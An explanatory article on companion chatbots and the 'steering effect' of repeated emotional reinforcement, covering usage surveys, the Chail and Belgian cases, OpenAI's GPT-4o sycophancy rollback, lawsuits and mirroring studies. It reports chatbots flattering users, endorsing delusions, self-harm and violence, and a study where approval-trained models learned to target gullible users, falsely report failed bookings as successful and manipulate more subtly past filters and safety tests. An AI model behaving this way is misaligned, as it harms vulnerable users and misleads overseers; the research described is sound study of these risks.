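# Companion chatbots and the steering effect of repeated emotional reinforcement

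## Companion chatbots and what is meant by a steering effect

A companion chatbot is a computer program that people talk to as they would to a friend, partner or confidant. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of what a user writes. Some are sold as companions, such as Replika, which lets a user design one artificial friend or lover, and Character.AI, which offers a large cast of characters, many created by other users. Other people use a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT as a companion, though they may have first used it for practical tasks such as drafting an email. Psychiatrists, courts and lawmakers have had to consider whether warm, affirming replies, repeated over weeks or months, change what a person believes, wants and does.

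Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) distinguish "companion-first" systems from "assistant-first" ones in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources. Both count as companion chatbots when people use them for companionship. The distinction still matters when interpreting evidence, because Replika's users sought a companion and many of ChatGPT's did not.

Several features make these programs feel human. One is fluency. In an experiment that Li and colleagues cite, judges took a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of text conversations. Another feature is a stable persona, usually a hidden written instruction that gives the chatbot a name, a history and a manner. Memory across sessions works in a similar way. The software saves facts from earlier chats and adds them to later ones, so the chatbot can ask on Thursday about Monday's job interview. The chatbot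 is also available at any hour, unlike a human friend.

Chatbots also simulate feeling. A chatbot can write that it missed the user because its training text is full of people writing such things. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) describe the exchange as lopsided because the user discloses and the system responds without vulnerability or accountability. In one experiment they discuss, participants often rated AI replies as more empathic than human ones but still generally preferred to receive empathy from a human.

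### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship depend heavily on the question asked. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. They found that 49% used chatbots, 44% used ChatGPT, and roughly a quarter used a chatbot every day. One in ten adults, and one in five of those under 30, had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a chart from the same survey, shows that only 4% chose companionship.

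British figures look higher. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in a survey of 2,028 people that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. This category included companionship and social interaction as well as support, which may explain much of the gap with Pew's 10%. Apps built for these purposes account for little of this use. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*, a news report on the survey, puts the figure for bots designed as friends or romantic partners at 5%. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) found a similar pattern among another 2,000 adults, with 31% of regular users seeking personal and emotional support and only a small minority using companion apps.

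Estimates for teenagers vary even more. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, with over half using them at least a few times a month. But *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that only 12% of the same age group had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The Pew Research Center (2026), which ran that survey, reports that 16% had used one for casual conversation.

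The definition accounts for some of the difference. Common Sense Media, a US child-safety group, asked 1,060 teenagers about "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and counted ChatGPT when teenagers used it that way (Axios, *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks*, 2025). Michael Robb, the group's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots. The 72% is best read as a high estimate of the share of teenagers who have ever tried a companion chatbot.

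A later Common Sense Media survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of those who had done so sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Only 5% of all the children surveyed would take such a problem to a chatbot first.

### Reinforcement in two senses

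In machine learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a stage of training. People read two or more candidate replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use many of these judgements to train a second model to predict how highly a person would rate a reply, then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often. A company can also use signals from ordinary users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button.

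The method makes models more helpful and polite, but Li and colleagues note that it can also make them so deferential that they agree too readily in ambiguous situations. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests support. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the update made the model sycophantic.

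In psychology, the learner is the person, and a consequence reinforces a behaviour if it makes the person more likely to repeat it. Emotional reinforcement is therefore a reply that feels good (praise, affection, agreement, sympathy) and so makes the user more likely to repeat what prompted it, whether that was opening the app, confiding a worry or voicing a suspicion.

Suppose a user, Anna, tells a companion chatbot one evening that her colleagues went to lunch without her and must be planning to push her out. The chatbot could reply that people often forget to ask, and that she could suggest lunch herself tomorrow. It could also reply that her instincts are good, that she deserves better people, and that it will always be there for her. Anna gets the second reply, feels understood and clicks the thumbs-up. The next evening she returns with a curt email from her manager as further proof.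 Meanwhile, the company pools her click with many others, and a later version of the model produces flattering replies slightly more often for all users. Anna, who by then holds her suspicion more firmly, gets more agreement with it.

The two halves of this loop run at different speeds. Anna can form a habit in a week, but the model changes only when the company retrains it, and her single click has almost no effect on that training. Within a conversation, its replies adapt without retraining, because each one depends on what she has already written and what the memory feature has stored about her. Each half can also happen without the other. For example, a model that nobody had trained on approval could still comfort Anna into coming back. Maurich Novelli and colleagues argue that such a loop may amplify false beliefs and distress, even in people who use chatbots mostly for practical tasks.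 They synthesize existing literature without new data, and say that little is known about long-term effects.

### The steering effect and its three links

The phrase "steering effect" has no fixed technical definition. A workable one is a lasting change in what a user believes, wants or chooses, produced by repeated emotionally rewarding replies. This excludes a lift in mood that lasts only an evening, and changes that would have happened anyway, even if they closely follow the conversations. It also excludes ordinary persuasion by argument, which doesn't rely on emotional reward, though chatbots are good at that too. When the AI Security Institute measured how far models could shift political attitudes in conversation, the most effective strategy was to supply a great deal of information.

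The definition doesn't require the change to be intended or bad. If two months of encouragement from a chatbot got a lonely man to join a choir and stay in it, that would be a steering effect.

To show that a chatbot has steered someone, one has to establish three links:

1. Rewarding replies bring the user back.
2. Repeated use strengthens an attachment or a belief.
3. The attachment or belief changes what the user chooses.

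Any of them can fail while the others hold. A person may talk to a chatbot every day and feel little for it, or may grow deeply fond of it without changing how they live.

Return visits are the easiest part to test, because researchers can randomly assign people a warmer or colder version of a chatbot and count who comes back. But a return visit does not prove that someone enjoyed the chatbot, since people can want more of an activity without liking it.

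Attachment and belief take longer to build and are hard to study with surveys. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. According to the survey's report, these figures cannot show whether AI use makes children lonelier or lonely children use more AI.

The AI Security Institute monitored a Reddit forum for Character.AI users, with about 2.5 million members, during service outages. In one outage, posting rose to more than 30 times its usual hourly rate, and many posters described withdrawal-like anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. This is suggestive, but an outage at any popular service will fill its forum with complaints, and the people who post there are probably among the keenest users.

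Changes in people's choices are the hardest effects to observe because most happen away from the screen. Researchers have to follow people for weeks, rely on self-reports, or study records of cases that went badly wrong.

A steering effect is easy to confuse with a steering vector, which is a direction that engineers add to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply) to make it show more or less of a trait such as warmth. The vector steers the model, though an experimenter may use it to study how a warmer model affects people.

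In conversational steering, the chatbot proposes where a chat should go next and the user follows. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot they had built and given conversational goals that the participants did not know about. Some participants felt pushed when Day kept asking for more about how something had felt, and thought it was deliberately taking over when it said it was bored and changed the subject. But participants could also give minimal answers, write nonsense or leave, and the researchers concluded that the two sides negotiated control turn by turn. Being led from one topic to another is much less significant than a steering effect, which has to outlast the conversation.

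### ELIZA and two early incidents

People confided in chatbots long before anyone trained one on approval. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* describes how the program found a keyword in the user's sentence and reflected it back as a simple phrase or question. If that failed, it used stock prompts such as "please go on". People held long conversations with it and revealed intimate details of their lives.

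This unsettled Weizenbaum, who had never meant to build a therapeutic tool. His friend Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who had worked in a state hospital where patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month, saw promise in it, according to 99% Invisible. ELIZA stored no memories and never declared love, so people evidently need very little encouragement to confide in a machine. Two incidents from the early 2020s come up often in arguments about whether doing so changes them.

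On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was armed and said he was there to kill the Queen. The fullest public account is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023). Chail had joined Replika on 2 December, created a character called Sarai, and spent much of the month talking to it. He told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him.

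Some of Sarai's replies encouraged his plan and others discouraged it. When he asked if he was mad or delusional, Sarai replied that it did not think so, and when he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. But it also told him that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it wrote that it would never let him die, but also agreed that they would be united in death.

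The psychiatrists in the case disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but two on opposite sides of that question both attributed some role to the chatbot. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought that in his lonely and suicidal state he would have been especially vulnerable to its encouragement. Professor Blackwood, for the prosecution, thought that its supportive replies may have bolstered his intentions.

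The dates suggest that the chatbot, Sarai, did not give Chail the idea. He said he had conceived the plan in early 2021, and he had obtained his weapon in November, before Sarai existed. The judge found that the idea also pre-dated his mental illness. Sarai may have hardened his resolve, since he told Dr Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor". But the chatbot may also have helped to stop him. He told police that he gave himself up because he remembered hearing that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted that these were Sarai's words and that they led him to abandon the plan. RTÉ's *Man jailed for nine years for threatening to kill queen with crossbow* reports that Chail received a nine-year sentence, to begin in a high-security psychiatric hospital.

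The Belgian case is much less well documented. In March 2023 the newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties, a health researcher and father of two whom it called Pierre, had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot character named Eliza. Its article, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), is the main source and is based on an interview with his widow, who stayed anonymous, and on chat logs that the newspaper read.

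The character ran on Chai, an app where users chat with ready-made personas or write their own. In a Vice article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Chai's founders said the app had about 5 million users. The underlying model was GPT-J, an open-source system, as Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* reports, though some coverage named ChatGPT.

La Libre read the logs and found that Eliza almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. Eliza told him that he loved it more than his wife, and it promised that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity through artificial intelligence, and La Libre found no attempt to dissuade him. His widow is convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and a psychiatrist who saw him occasionally felt the same.

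Pierre's troubles also began before he used the chatbot. His anxiety about the climate dated back about two years, and a year before his death his wife had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him. La Libre says his conviction that artificial intelligence would save the planet came from Eliza. But in his widow's account, he placed all his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence as his despair grew, apparently before the chats began. If so, the chatbot echoed a belief he already held, and the published extracts aren't enough to establish how much it added in six weeks.

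## GPT-4o: a chatbot trained on user approval, and the lawsuits over it

In the example of Anna, a company pooled her thumbs-up with many others, and a later version of the chatbot flattered everyone slightly more. OpenAI did something close to this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, which it had added to ChatGPT in May 2024. An update made the model so eager to please that OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of the mistake. The lawsuits over ChatGPT began that August. Most describe conversations that went on for months. Some of these conversations took place before the update and some after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, so the update cannot explain them all.

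### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company revises a model. Engineers first train it on good answers written by people or by other models. Then they run reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score whether each reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

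The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A user asks ChatGPT about her plan to leave a steady job and sell home-made candles. A candid reply would point out that her savings would last four months and suggest that she start at weekends. A flattering one would praise her courage and tell her to trust herself, with a few sound tips on pricing. Suppose the main signal, for quality, gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.7, while the approval signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the training software multiplies approval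 by a weight *w* and adds it to quality, the candid reply scores 0.8 + 0.5*w* and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.9*w*. The flattering reply therefore scores higher when *w* is above 0.25.

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.850 | 0.790 |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 0.50 | 1.050 | 1.150 |

At the tipping point, approval carries only a fifth of the combined weight (0.25 out of 1.25). Even when quality counts for much more than approval, the worse reply can score higher because it is only slightly worse and much more pleasant to read. OpenAI's posts don't give the actual weights, so nobody outside the company can say how far past such a point GPT-4o went.

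Users also give a thumbs-up within seconds, too early to reflect most of what matters, such as whether the candle business fails in the autumn. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help in cases like the candle business, but it might do less for someone who has come to depend on the chatbot, because such a person can stay satisfied for a long time.

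The update also added newer data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company later saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it generally did.

### Why testing missed it, and the rollback

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already working on emotional reliance.

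OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version, but this was weak reassurance. The comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which engineers had just used as a reward in training, so the model would naturally do well on it.

The best warning came from staff who talked to the model, some of whom said it felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good numbers and launched the model, a decision it later said "was the wrong call".

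The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company could see problems with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instruction that the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that the withdrawn version had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. But OpenAI's posts describe only what the model did and include no measurements of what users came to believe or do. A few days is also a short time for a steering effect to develop. The episode is good evidence that user approval changes the chatbot, but it provides very little evidence about whether the chatbot then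 changes users.

OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, to add sycophancy tests and to take hands-on testers more seriously. It also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

### An earlier warning from simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) described a version of the same training in which user approval was the only reward, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to users simulated by language models, and the researchers collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for its replies. They retrained the model on those ratings and repeated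 the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

The experiments covered four settings. In the first, the model acted as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as start using a drug again. In the second, people asked for advice on whether to try something harmful. In the third, they asked political questions. In the fourth, they asked the model to book a ticket but could not see that its booking tool was broken.

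Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist model encouraged violence, theft and drug use in people who welcomed it. The adviser left out the drawbacks of bad choices and greatly increased the share of users who made them. On political questions, the model agreed with whatever view it detected, however extreme. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk the customer out of the trip.

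The researchers had so far assumed that every user would reward bad advice, which is implausible for therapy, so they then made only some users easy to exploit. The background text for those users hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the text for the rest suggested independence. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes. It still gave everyone else appropriate advice, so a random sample of its conversations would have contained mostly good ones.

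Obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations was somewhat more effective, though in some settings the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers gave the models a private space to write out their reasoning, the models mostly wrote justifications for whatever the training had rewarded.

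The study used simulated users in conversations of one or two exchanges, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. Their experiment therefore cannot show that months of approval would change a human user. It shows what a model can learn when approval is its only goal, whereas a commercial model is also trained on other reward signals. Williams and colleagues cite work from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which found a related problem with factual and coding questions: training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers.

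The GPT-4o update later provided a milder case with real users. OpenAI reported that the model had become more flattering in general, but did not report that it had singled out vulnerable people. That possibility is still hard to dismiss, because a chatbot with a memory can store the kind of personal background that served as the cue in the simulation.

### The lawsuits of 2025

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, Adam's exchanges with ChatGPT gradually became friendlier and he began to open up about his life. The complaint says ChatGPT "had transitioned into the role of confidant and therapist". The family says OpenAI's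 systems recorded the themes of these conversations in detail and could have stopped them or sent them to a human reviewer. According to the complaint, the company used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not to interrupt talk of self-harm.

Adam died about two weeks before the April update, so the version OpenAI withdrew could not have contributed to his death. His family's case is about the ordinary design of GPT-4o. In its answer to the lawsuit that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, blamed misuse of the product, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both descriptions of the logs could be accurate. Sarai's messages to Jaswant Singh Chail were also mixed, and ChatGPT could have referred Adam to a helpline a hundred times while thousands of other messages made it easier to turn to the chatbot instead.

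On 6 November 2025 Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits in California. Tech Justice Law Project says the suits represent the families of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti, who died by suicide. It says they also represent Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who survived delusions that it blames on GPT-4o. It says the harms to the survivors include involuntary commitment, debt and damage to their professional reputations. The two organisations had worked together on earlier suits against Character.AI.

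McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the family in the Shamblin case alleges ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of a 23-year-old after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. Comparing a user's conversations before and after an upgrade is useful in principle. If they had been harmless for months and changed soon after the upgrade, that would suggest the new model was the cause, though something else in the user's life could have changed at the same time.

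All these suits share a theory of harm. In a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through a memory that stores intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, heightened sycophancy, a push towards further exchanges, and constant availability that can displace human relationships. They claim that users kept returning and became attached, and that this attachment led to injury or death. OpenAI's posts give limited support to the claim about intent. The posts show that by May 2025 the company knew ratings could reward agreeable replies, but they describe the sycophancy of the April update as a mistake, and the company reversed it.

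A lawsuit filed on 11 December 2025 concerns harm to someone other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself that August. Her heirs sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reports that they allege ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. By their account, the chatbot turned a general suspicion into suspicion of one person who lived in his house. If the logs support this, it will matter a great deal whether ChatGPT named his mother first or agreed after he had named her.

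Soelberg's own estate filed a second suit on 29 December, in federal court. It concerns his suicide and is called *Lyons v. OpenAI*.

### The filings of 2026

Plaintiffs brought many more cases in 2026, some more closely related to emotional reinforcement than others. In April, families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the site of a school shooting in February, filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. Michigan Public (2026) reports that they mainly fault OpenAI for not telling the authorities about the shooter, whose account it had flagged for planning gun violence. They also call the version of ChatGPT she used dangerously defective. In May, the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who had died of an accidental overdose, sued over what they called GPT-4o's role as a "drug coach". According to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*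 (2026), they allege that it normalised dangerous drug use and gave detailed advice. If so, it would be hard to separate the effects of the encouragement from those of the information.

Delusions are central to two other cases. A woman sued in April, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* summarises the suit of a California man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that he shared intense delusions with the chatbot and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He accepts in his complaint that the delusions came first, so a court would have to judge how much worse the chatbot made them.

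Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, filed four suits with other lawyers on 14 October. In three of them, the alleged change took months. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted an authoritative source of information. Both allege that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they became psychotic, and both are now recovering.

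The third case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) sets out the family's account. Mathias began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. The suit alleges that ChatGPT then acted as a philosophy mentor and raised existential ideas he had not asked about. In late March 2026 he began to express suicidal thoughts. The family says ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticised death.

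Mathias's father says that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Any long conversation about Stoic and Aristotelian ideas, like theirs, would contain those words. It matters more who introduced the darker claims, which the transcripts should show. The father's lawyers say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Chail and the Belgian man called Pierre had both been in trouble before they began using their chatbots. If the lawyers are right, earlier trouble is a weaker explanation in Mathias's case, although teenagers do hide distress from their families.

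OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months before Mathias died, so his last conversations were presumably with a later model. The alleged influence also came partly from ideas. It would count as a steering effect, in the sense used here, only if the chatbot's mentor-like warmth or interest kept him coming back and made those ideas more influential.

States have taken up the same theory. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states coordinated their suits, which share long identical passages, but filed them separately. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. They cite sycophancy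 and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Because a deception claim depends on what OpenAI said and knew, these cases may reveal a lot about the company without settling what happened to any one user.

### OpenAI's defence and the rulings so far

OpenAI argues in court that ChatGPT is a service. This matters because strict product liability applies to products. Under that rule, an injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The families reply that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects like any other. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, May 2026) also lists as open questions free speech and Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from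 liability for what other people post.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate twelve cases under one judge because they raise common questions. They include Raine's, the seven from November and the suit over Suzanne Adams's death. OpenAI supported the request, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, opposed it. Murphy found the cases complex and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. He made no finding about what ChatGPT had done.

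In March, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the federal suit brought by Soelberg's estate, saying it largely repeated the state case. Daily Journal (2026) reports that Judge Seeborg refused on 13 April because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue. The same day, a state judge, Harold Kahn, ordered OpenAI to keep the alleged stalker's account suspended until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes this as a temporary restraining order, which judges use to prevent harm before weighing the evidence.

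Focal News reported that the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases under Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026. The table shows the last reported step in the main suits.

| Suit | Filed | Last reported step, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | August 2025 | Coordinated in February 2026; the joint proceeding is open |
| Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking, Fox (for Ceccanti), Madden, Brooks, Irwin | November 2025 | Coordinated in February 2026; the joint proceeding is open |
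| Estate of Suzanne Adams | December 2025 | Coordinated in February 2026; the joint proceeding is open |
| Soelberg's estate (Lyons) | December 2025 | Federal judge refused to dismiss it in April 2026 |
| Woman alleging harassment | April 2026 | Temporary order against the man's account, to 6 May 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge families | April 2026 | Filed in federal court |
| Nelson | May 2026 | Filed in San Francisco |
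| Florida | June 2026 | Filed in state court |
| Habib | October 2026 | Part of the coordinated group |
| Hill, Works, Gates | October 2026 | Lawyers expected them to join the coordinated group |
| Eight state attorneys general | October 2026 | Filed in eight state courts |

As evidence about steering, the complaints have an obvious weakness. Lawyers choose which messages to quote, and they take on clients whom something terrible has happened to. Millions of people had similar conversations and came to no such harm, and none of them appears in a complaint. The number of suits therefore can't show how common the harm is. (OpenAI's own estimates of how many users are in crisis are a better place to start on that question, as are studies of complete chat logs.)

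The cases may still produce evidence that researchers can't easily get. The plaintiffs expect to examine terabytes of electronic data, which could include full transcripts and internal tests of what made users return. A trial would also have to address whether the person would have acted differently without the chatbot, which the complaints can leave aside.

### Losing GPT-4o

Some users tried to keep GPT-4o while families were suing over it. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and those who had treated GPT-4o as a friend or partner described its removal as a loss. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The company permanently retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users who were attached to it protested again.

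The August backlash prompted researchers at the University of Toronto to study people who had formed relationships with general-purpose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people, 11 of them women, and analysed 43 survey responses. They also collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members. Survey participants needed to have been in a close romantic or platonic relationship with a chatbot for at least two months. Many people in these communities disliked the word "user" because they felt it belittled their experience.

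Participants disagreed about how far a companion could act on its own intentions and how much freedom the company allowed it. Their beliefs affected how they behaved. Some, for example, felt they had to treat the companion with respect or get to know it better.

The companies that ran the chatbots disrupted these relationships the most. Participants found the withdrawal of models and new safety limits harder to deal with than the opinions of friends, online communities or the public. A human partner may change or leave, but a company could alter the chatbot's manner overnight for every customer at once, for reasons unrelated to any of them. Lee and colleagues note that earlier research on Replika and another companion app also found serious emotional harm after updates.

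To recover what they had lost, some people wrote instructions describing how the companion should behave, and others moved it to a different company's chatbot. Lee and colleagues call these actions "steering strategies", in which the person steers the chatbot. But the effort is also some evidence that people were attached to the companion and that this attachment affected their choices, since they spent time rebuilding one particular character when many other chatbots were available.

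How far this applies to other people is uncertain. Lee and colleagues recruited mainly through companion communities, where the most committed people gather, and they do not claim that the survey results generalise. They discarded most of the 502 survey responses they received as spam or low quality. They gathered their data between October and December 2025, so the study covers reactions to the first withdrawal but not the final retirement. Grief also does not show whether a relationship was good for someone, since people can mourn a companion that crowded out their friends as well as one that helped them through a bad year.

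OpenAI wavered over how much intimacy to offer. In October 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would support mature content for age-verified adults, but in March 2026 it abandoned the plan. Lee and colleagues note that the reported reasons included concerns about emotional over-attachment. Users' approval had already influenced the company without passing through a reward signal in August 2025, when OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o because enough people had asked for it.

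## Companion apps that mirror feelings and resist goodbyes

Replika, Character.AI and their competitors are sold for companionship, unlike ChatGPT. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they generally earn more when people stay longer and come back. The chatbots reflect a user's mood, and many object when the user tries to leave. Researchers have studied both behaviours, which could help keep people using the apps.

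### How closely chatbots track a user's mood

In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied mirroring in more than 30,000 chat screenshots that people posted in 2022 and 2023 to Reddit forums about companion apps. Software extracted the text with about 90% accuracy and identified who wrote each message. The researchers merged consecutive messages from the same sender into one turn, then paired each user turn with the chatbot's next reply. A second program scored every turn from 0 to 1 on eight emotions, including joy, love, sadness and anger.

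The chatbots' emotion scores rose with the users', but by less, especially for anger. When a user's joy score was 0.3 higher, the reply's joy score was about 0.1 higher on average. The same difference in anger came with a rise of only about 0.03. Overall, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than the users did, and less anger and disgust.

Chu and colleagues also report that the emotional profiles of a user's turn and the chatbot's reply had an average similarity of 0.46, well above zero. This is weak evidence of mirroring because the scores can't be negative, so even unrelated messages can't have a similarity below zero. In a better test, the emotions of users and chatbots followed more similar courses in real conversations than when users and chatbots were matched at random. This suggests that the chatbots were responding to the person and weren't just cheerful with everyone.

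The researchers then looked at emotional spikes, meaning the first user turn in a conversation to score above 0.5 on any emotion. For all eight emotions, the chatbot's next reply scored higher on that emotion than its replies usually did. Chu and colleagues call this amplification, but they compared the reply with the chatbot's own average, not with the user's level. An angrier reply than usual can still be much calmer than the message that prompted it. The scores also don't distinguish sympathy from escalation, since a kind reply to a grieving person will contain sad words.

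Replies to abusive or dangerous messages are more worrying. Chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of extreme sexual or violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. These figures are imprecise because a language model sorted the replies and matched human judgements only 61% of the time. People also tend to post the strangest excerpts from their chats, usually about five turns long, so the collection overrepresents extreme exchanges.

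Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, avoided that selection problem by generating the conversations themselves. They had a language model play nine users with conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, and collected 1,674 replies from Replika. The simulated users expressed a wide range of emotions, but curiosity was the main emotion in 40% of Replika's replies and caring in another 21%. Anger and annoyance hardly appeared. This looks more like steady, interested kindness than mirroring. Other apps may differ because their characters can play angry or cruel roles.

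Replika used a kind tone, but Juneja and Lomidze found that it often went along with what simulated users said about self-harm, restricting food or violent fantasies. They classed 15% of its replies as harmful overall, and 62.5% when a user with an eating disorder talked about compensating for food they had eaten. The researchers had chosen risky scenarios, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But they show that a chatbot can endorse an idea without matching the emotion behind it, and the endorsement matters more for what a user comes to believe.

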